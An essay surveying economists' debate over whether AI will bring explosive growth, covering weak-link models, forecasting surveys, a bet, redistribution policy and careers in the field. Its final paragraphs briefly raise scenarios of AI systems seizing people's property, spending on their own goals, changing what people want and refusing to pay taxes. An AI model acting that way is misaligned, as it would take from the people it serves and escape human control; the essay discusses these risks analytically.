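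They then estimate how much unlimited AI would add to GDP today. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer at an elasticity of 1/2, and less at 0.3. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. If AI did all of it without limit, GDP would rise by 18%. That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If half of all workers do cognitive work and could switch to the remaining human tasks without loss, the same formula gives a gain of nearly 50%, before any new investment.

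Jones and Tonetti find that machines have historically improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth came from steadily moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of later TFP growth would not have happened.

For this history, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction machines were doing in each period. They find that if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the business sector drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their central historical finding therefore depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates.

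They simulate a future economy in which automation and research speed each other up. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040.

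In this model, weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. Even in the slow case, where some human tasks always remain but their share shrinks towards zero, growth approaches 19% a year in the very long run. That figure depends heavily on the assumed feedback strength of 0.95. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9%, while anything above 1 would produce an explosion. The model is much more informative about the next few decades, when the paths with and without permanent human tasks hardly differ.

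Jones also notes that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because damaging one link is enough to do great harm, while large benefits require strengthening nearly all of them. In his example, a criminal uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system. Someone who accepts his slow growth path therefore still has a reason to study powerful AI now.

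### Replies to Jones and Tonetti

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responded to Jones and Tonetti's January draft, in which output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without faster growth. He finds little in the model that is specific to AI. For example, its new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have every incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Its parameters are drawn from decades of data, although AI may change how research works.

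The objection about incentives is weaker than the one about the missing loop, because firms had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, and the bottlenecks still eased slowly. Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" whose number can grow quickly. In the model, machines can already replace people completely within a task, so adding digital workers amounts to assuming that many more tasks will soon become automatable. He concedes that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. The March version partly answers his complaint, because its computer-industry case shows what a sharp break with the past would do.

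In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger at Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to robots. He expects machines that can do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as tasks that people will probably do for decades. If robots can do the tasks that production depends on, the elasticity no longer holds growth back in the same way, because no slowly improving human task remains to limit output, though energy or materials might still do so. His argument depends on the robots, and his evidence for them is mainly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which he assumes will carry over to physical ones.

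### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is near, and they insist that their baseline of 4–5% a year is not a forecast. The baseline implies that output doubles over 15 years, the same increase as in the ten-task example when AI takes over half of the tasks and the displaced workers stay idle.

In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy, including firms that are slow to reorganise. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, although cheap goods tend to take up less of a budget and some buyers will want a human teacher or a house on scarce land. Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI must automate research and make technology grow explosively.

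If each assumption had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. The true figure would be higher because they are not independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably speed up automation elsewhere too. The fifth assumption may not even be necessary. In Trammell and Korinek's survey, an economy that fully automates production can grow by 20% a year while technology improves by only 1%, but this is a long-run result that assumes the first two conditions already hold. Those two conditions raise the bottleneck argument again, for firms and for shoppers, and the conclusion depends mostly on them.

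Moll has put money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that he and four others agreed in August 2026. The fast-growth side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho.

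At these odds the fast-growth side breaks even if the probability is 20%, so MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher than that and Moll's should think it is lower. MacAskill's side may also have wanted generous odds because money would be worth less to them if the world suddenly became much richer. The threshold is only half the rate that economists call explosive, but reaching it would require AI to arrive and transform the economy within about seven years. Moll could therefore win even if AGI exists by 2033, if the rest of the economy takes longer to catch up.

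## Where the two sides part, and the way into AI governance research

If growth stays low and Moll wins his bet, we won't know from that alone whether AI improved too slowly or improved very fast but changed the economy little. Tom Cunningham argued in October 2025 that the dispute is mainly about how fast AI will improve, and that forecasters largely agree about the economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking people about both AI progress and its economic effects.

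### What economists expect from rapid AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost. It can replace any freelance software engineer and finish years of research in months, and robots can help in any home or factory.

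On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% probability, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual American GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
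| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The low forecasts for 2025–2029 are not very surprising, because most of those years would pass before rapid AI existed. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more surprising, because by then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years. Yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%, with a 10% chance that it exceeds 7%. The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

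Karger and colleagues then break down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84% of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario will happen. They conclude that Cunningham is wrong and that economists disagree mostly about the effects of capable AI.

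The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists expect rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid AI would bring growth of 30%, the same move would raise it by more than 3.5 points, and disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. The result is therefore good evidence about disagreement among economists, but weaker evidence about what divides them from people who expect explosive growth.

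Karger and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine very different robots, so some of the 16% could be disagreement about AI. The sample may also have missed people with the most extreme expectations. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

### "Most tasks" and "all tasks"

In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham finds the survey's forecasts hard to reconcile with standard growth models. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task a person can, including physical tasks through a robot, and he thinks the rapid scenario comes close to this. He supposes there are 100 million AI workers in 2030, each equivalent to one person, and that their number doubles every year. Once they far outnumber people, the effective workforce doubles every year too. Cunningham says this would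 raise GDP by a third each year, but in the Cobb-Douglas function he uses, with a labour share of two thirds, the rise is 59%, even before any new investment in other capital.

He also answers the point about slow adoption. Suppose potential output doubles every year and actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has nearly tripled. But this calculation assumes that the doubling continues. If customers adopt AI slowly, investors may not keep paying for twice as many chips every year.

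Cunningham says that if some tasks still need people, AGI has not arrived. He concludes that economists like Jones, who expect bottlenecks to keep growth modest, must think AGI is decades away, which would make the dispute about AI after all.

Cunningham and the survey conflict partly because they assume different levels of AI capability. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, while Cunningham defines AGI as surpassing them at *every* task. In the weak-link calculations, nearly all of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so an economist can consistently expect moderate growth in the rapid scenario and enormous growth from AGI. With tight bottlenecks, AI that does 90% of tasks multiplies output by only 2.7. Over 20 years, that is about 5% growth a year, close to the AI specialists' forecast. The economists' forecast of 3.5% requires even tighter bottlenecks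 or very slow adoption.

Some people have told Cunningham that the forecasts are moderate because AGI could either raise GDP or wreck it. He replies that the pessimistic end of the forecasts should then be lower in the rapid scenario. But for 2025–2029, the economists' median 10th-percentile forecast is slightly higher with rapid progress (1.2%) than overall (1.0%).

### Why debate has not settled the question

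The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on Karger's survey, had already tried to bring the two sides together. In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median estimate was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. They then read each other's arguments, and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' had not changed. The institute then had 22 people with opposing views on AI spend 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

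In Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a sceptic who has debated explosive growth for years attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. Jones and Tonetti's model, for instance, produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can keep whichever assumptions they already favoured. They rely instead on beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

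This fits the survey, where economists often justified their forecasts with the history of electricity, cars and computers. If it is right, more debate will probably achieve little, but better measurements might help more, since several of the disputed assumptions concern things researchers can observe.

### Research that would inform policy

One of these is how much AI speeds up AI research, which largely determines whether the feedback loops in Davidson and colleagues' model take off. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, ran a pilot study on the consequences of such a speedup, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Governments need this kind of work to decide what AI companies must report about automated research and how much automation should trigger stricter rules. Benchmarks are a poor substitute because they mostly test software engineering. Researchers also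 have to choose which ideas to pursue, and that could become the bottleneck if AI speeds up the engineering.

Research on bottlenecks can help governments decide what to retrain people for. In Karger's survey, 72% of the economists supported paying for retraining, more than supported any other policy. Restrepo (2025), a theoretical chapter on the long-run effects of AGI, gives a reason for caution. It separates work that growth depends on from work the economy can grow without. As computing power expands, machines take over all of the first kind, and people may keep some of the second. Their wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If $3 worth of computing can do an hour of a counsellor's work, counsellors will eventually earn about $3 an hour, even if the job stays human. Retraining people for the tasks AI will take over last could therefore help for some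 years and then fail. Nobody knows how many years. Better records of which tasks machines have taken over would be valuable, since Jones and Tonetti had to rely on ChatGPT even for the history of automation.

If the labour share falls, governments will also have to decide what to tax. A 20% tax on wages raises 12% of GDP when workers receive 60% of national income, but only 2% when they receive 10%. Revenue from the same tax on capital income would rise from 8% of GDP to 18%. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare many redistribution proposals as AI goes from being a tool to doing all essential work. Because software is easy to copy, they expect computers and robots to become the scarce input and the owners of this hardware to receive nearly all income. They therefore favour giving everyone a share of the capital, or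 a basic income funded by capital taxes. Governments could also decide in advance when to act. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and capital accounts now, more generous unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches recession levels, and basic-income payments only if joblessness exceeds anything seen before.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) includes antitrust among eight areas that AGI would unsettle. In his simple model, machines can replace workers perfectly, so a company that controlled most of the machines would control most of the economy's supply of labour. Training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is cheap, which favours a few large firms. Economists could help competition authorities decide whether to break up such firms, regulate their prices or leave them alone. More competition would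 lower prices, but it might push companies to release systems before testing them properly.

Finally, anyone deciding whether to slow AI down has to weigh growth against the risk of catastrophe. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026) says in the newsletter post *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* that Americans should become more comfortable with losing their bet on AI, because the total investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. Two years of growth at 2.5% come to roughly $4,500 per American. If we value a life at $10 million, somewhat less than American regulators do, giving up that sum is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of dying by about 0.05 percentage points. But Wolfers counts only the investment. Someone who expects explosive growth would also count the income lost through delay, which could be many times larger, so the decision depends partly on the growth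 models.

### Ways into the field

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker quotes Cunningham's argument that AI has a more than 10% chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham argues that this would be an unprecedented shock, so economists should treat it as urgently as they treated the Second World War or COVID. This is the simplest version of the case for modelling rapid AGI, and it doesn't require robots because it covers only cognitive work.

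Becker, who works with Cunningham at METR, adds that the field is so small that a newcomer can contribute quickly. He wants economists to study when AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow and what governments should do about it. He suggests randomised trials of AI on real technical work, surveys that follow the same workers over time, and comparisons of people and AI on open-ended tasks, with experts judging the results. He also asks what data would be most useful to get from AI companies.

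Becker considers jobs and the spread of AI through the economy secondary, except where they affect what AI companies can produce. Karger's results suggest otherwise, since the spread of AI is one of the main things economists disagree about. The research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also covers innovation, relations between countries, the flow of information and human well-being. An earlier *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes methods that a newcomer could use, such as building new economic indicators, assessing AI task by task and simulating economies with AI agents.

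Stanford has run a summer course on the economics of transformative AI, mainly for graduate students. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, has offered one as well.

People already do this work in several kinds of organisation. MIT's FutureTech group studies whether AI gains abilities gradually or in sudden surges. *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026) covers this research. METR, which evaluates AI, employs Cunningham, who was an assistant professor in Stockholm and then an economist at OpenAI. METR lists his work as measuring AI capabilities and modelling how AI might improve itself. It has also advertised for someone to run data collection with human participants, a job that Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* recommended to empirical economists. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, both independent research institutes,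 also do this work. In the public sector, Ezra Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. He and his co-authors discussed their survey with staff at the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress. AI companies hire economists too, including Korinek at Anthropic, and can give them data on how customers use AI.

### Objections to doing this work

Working on AGI may hurt an academic's career. An economist who works on transformative AI wrote, in a comment on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, that publishing on it is "a nightmare", because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors prefer to play safe. Becker answers that speaking up is worth the risk of looking like a crank, and that if more economists do it, others who privately agree will join them, though this is easier to say from outside a university. The National Bureau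 of Economic Research's conference volume and the *Annual Review of Economics* have published work on AGI, which helps, but a young economist seeking tenure usually needs articles in the leading journals. Studies of existing AI are easier to publish, but the systems they test are often out of date by the time the studies appear. Repeating the same measurement with each new generation of AI is one way to keep such work current.

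Money from AI companies may also bias the results. Korinek and some of his co-authors work for a company that benefits if people believe AI will be powerful. Outsiders can at least change the assumptions in a published model and see how the results change. Moll and Imas use the Anthropic scenarios as evidence for their side, because growth reaches double digits only in the extreme one. But checking a model doesn't reveal which questions a company chose not to study, or which data it kept to itself. Giving outside researchers public funding and access to company data would do more to fill those gaps.

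Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the economics itself. He says that training in economics leads people to think of AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, when it could start companies, learn new skills and build more of itself. He expects the number of AGIs to explode instead of settling at an equilibrium, because extra AGIs would make further ones cheaper to produce and would not run out of useful work. Growth economists can answer much of this, since their models of full automation already include machines that build machines, and a market can balance supply and demand every day while both grow rapidly. It is harder to answer his other complaint, that economists study trade that benefits both sides, while a sufficiently powerful AI might gain more by taking what people own.

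Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) makes a similar point about property. Owning something often means that a state or company has recorded it in a database and that the state will enforce the record. A model in which people live off their shares after AGI therefore assumes that a government will still protect shareholders who have no other power. Kulveit also asks whether AIs will own capital and spend money on their own goals, and whether they will be able to change what people want. He calculates that a conclusion that depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, holds in only 0.6% of cases. The assumptions are probably related, so this exaggerates the problem, but even a few doubtful ones are enough to undermine a policy recommendation.

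He wants economists to continue. They can bring politics and military power into their models, or study a narrow question and state their assumptions clearly. Growiec and colleagues partly take the first approach by considering an economy that autonomous AI partly controls. They find that whether profits go to foreigners or to AIs makes no difference to the distribution of income within a country. However, the taxes they recommend work only if the government can still collect them, and an AI that controls much of the economy might be able to refuse to pay them.
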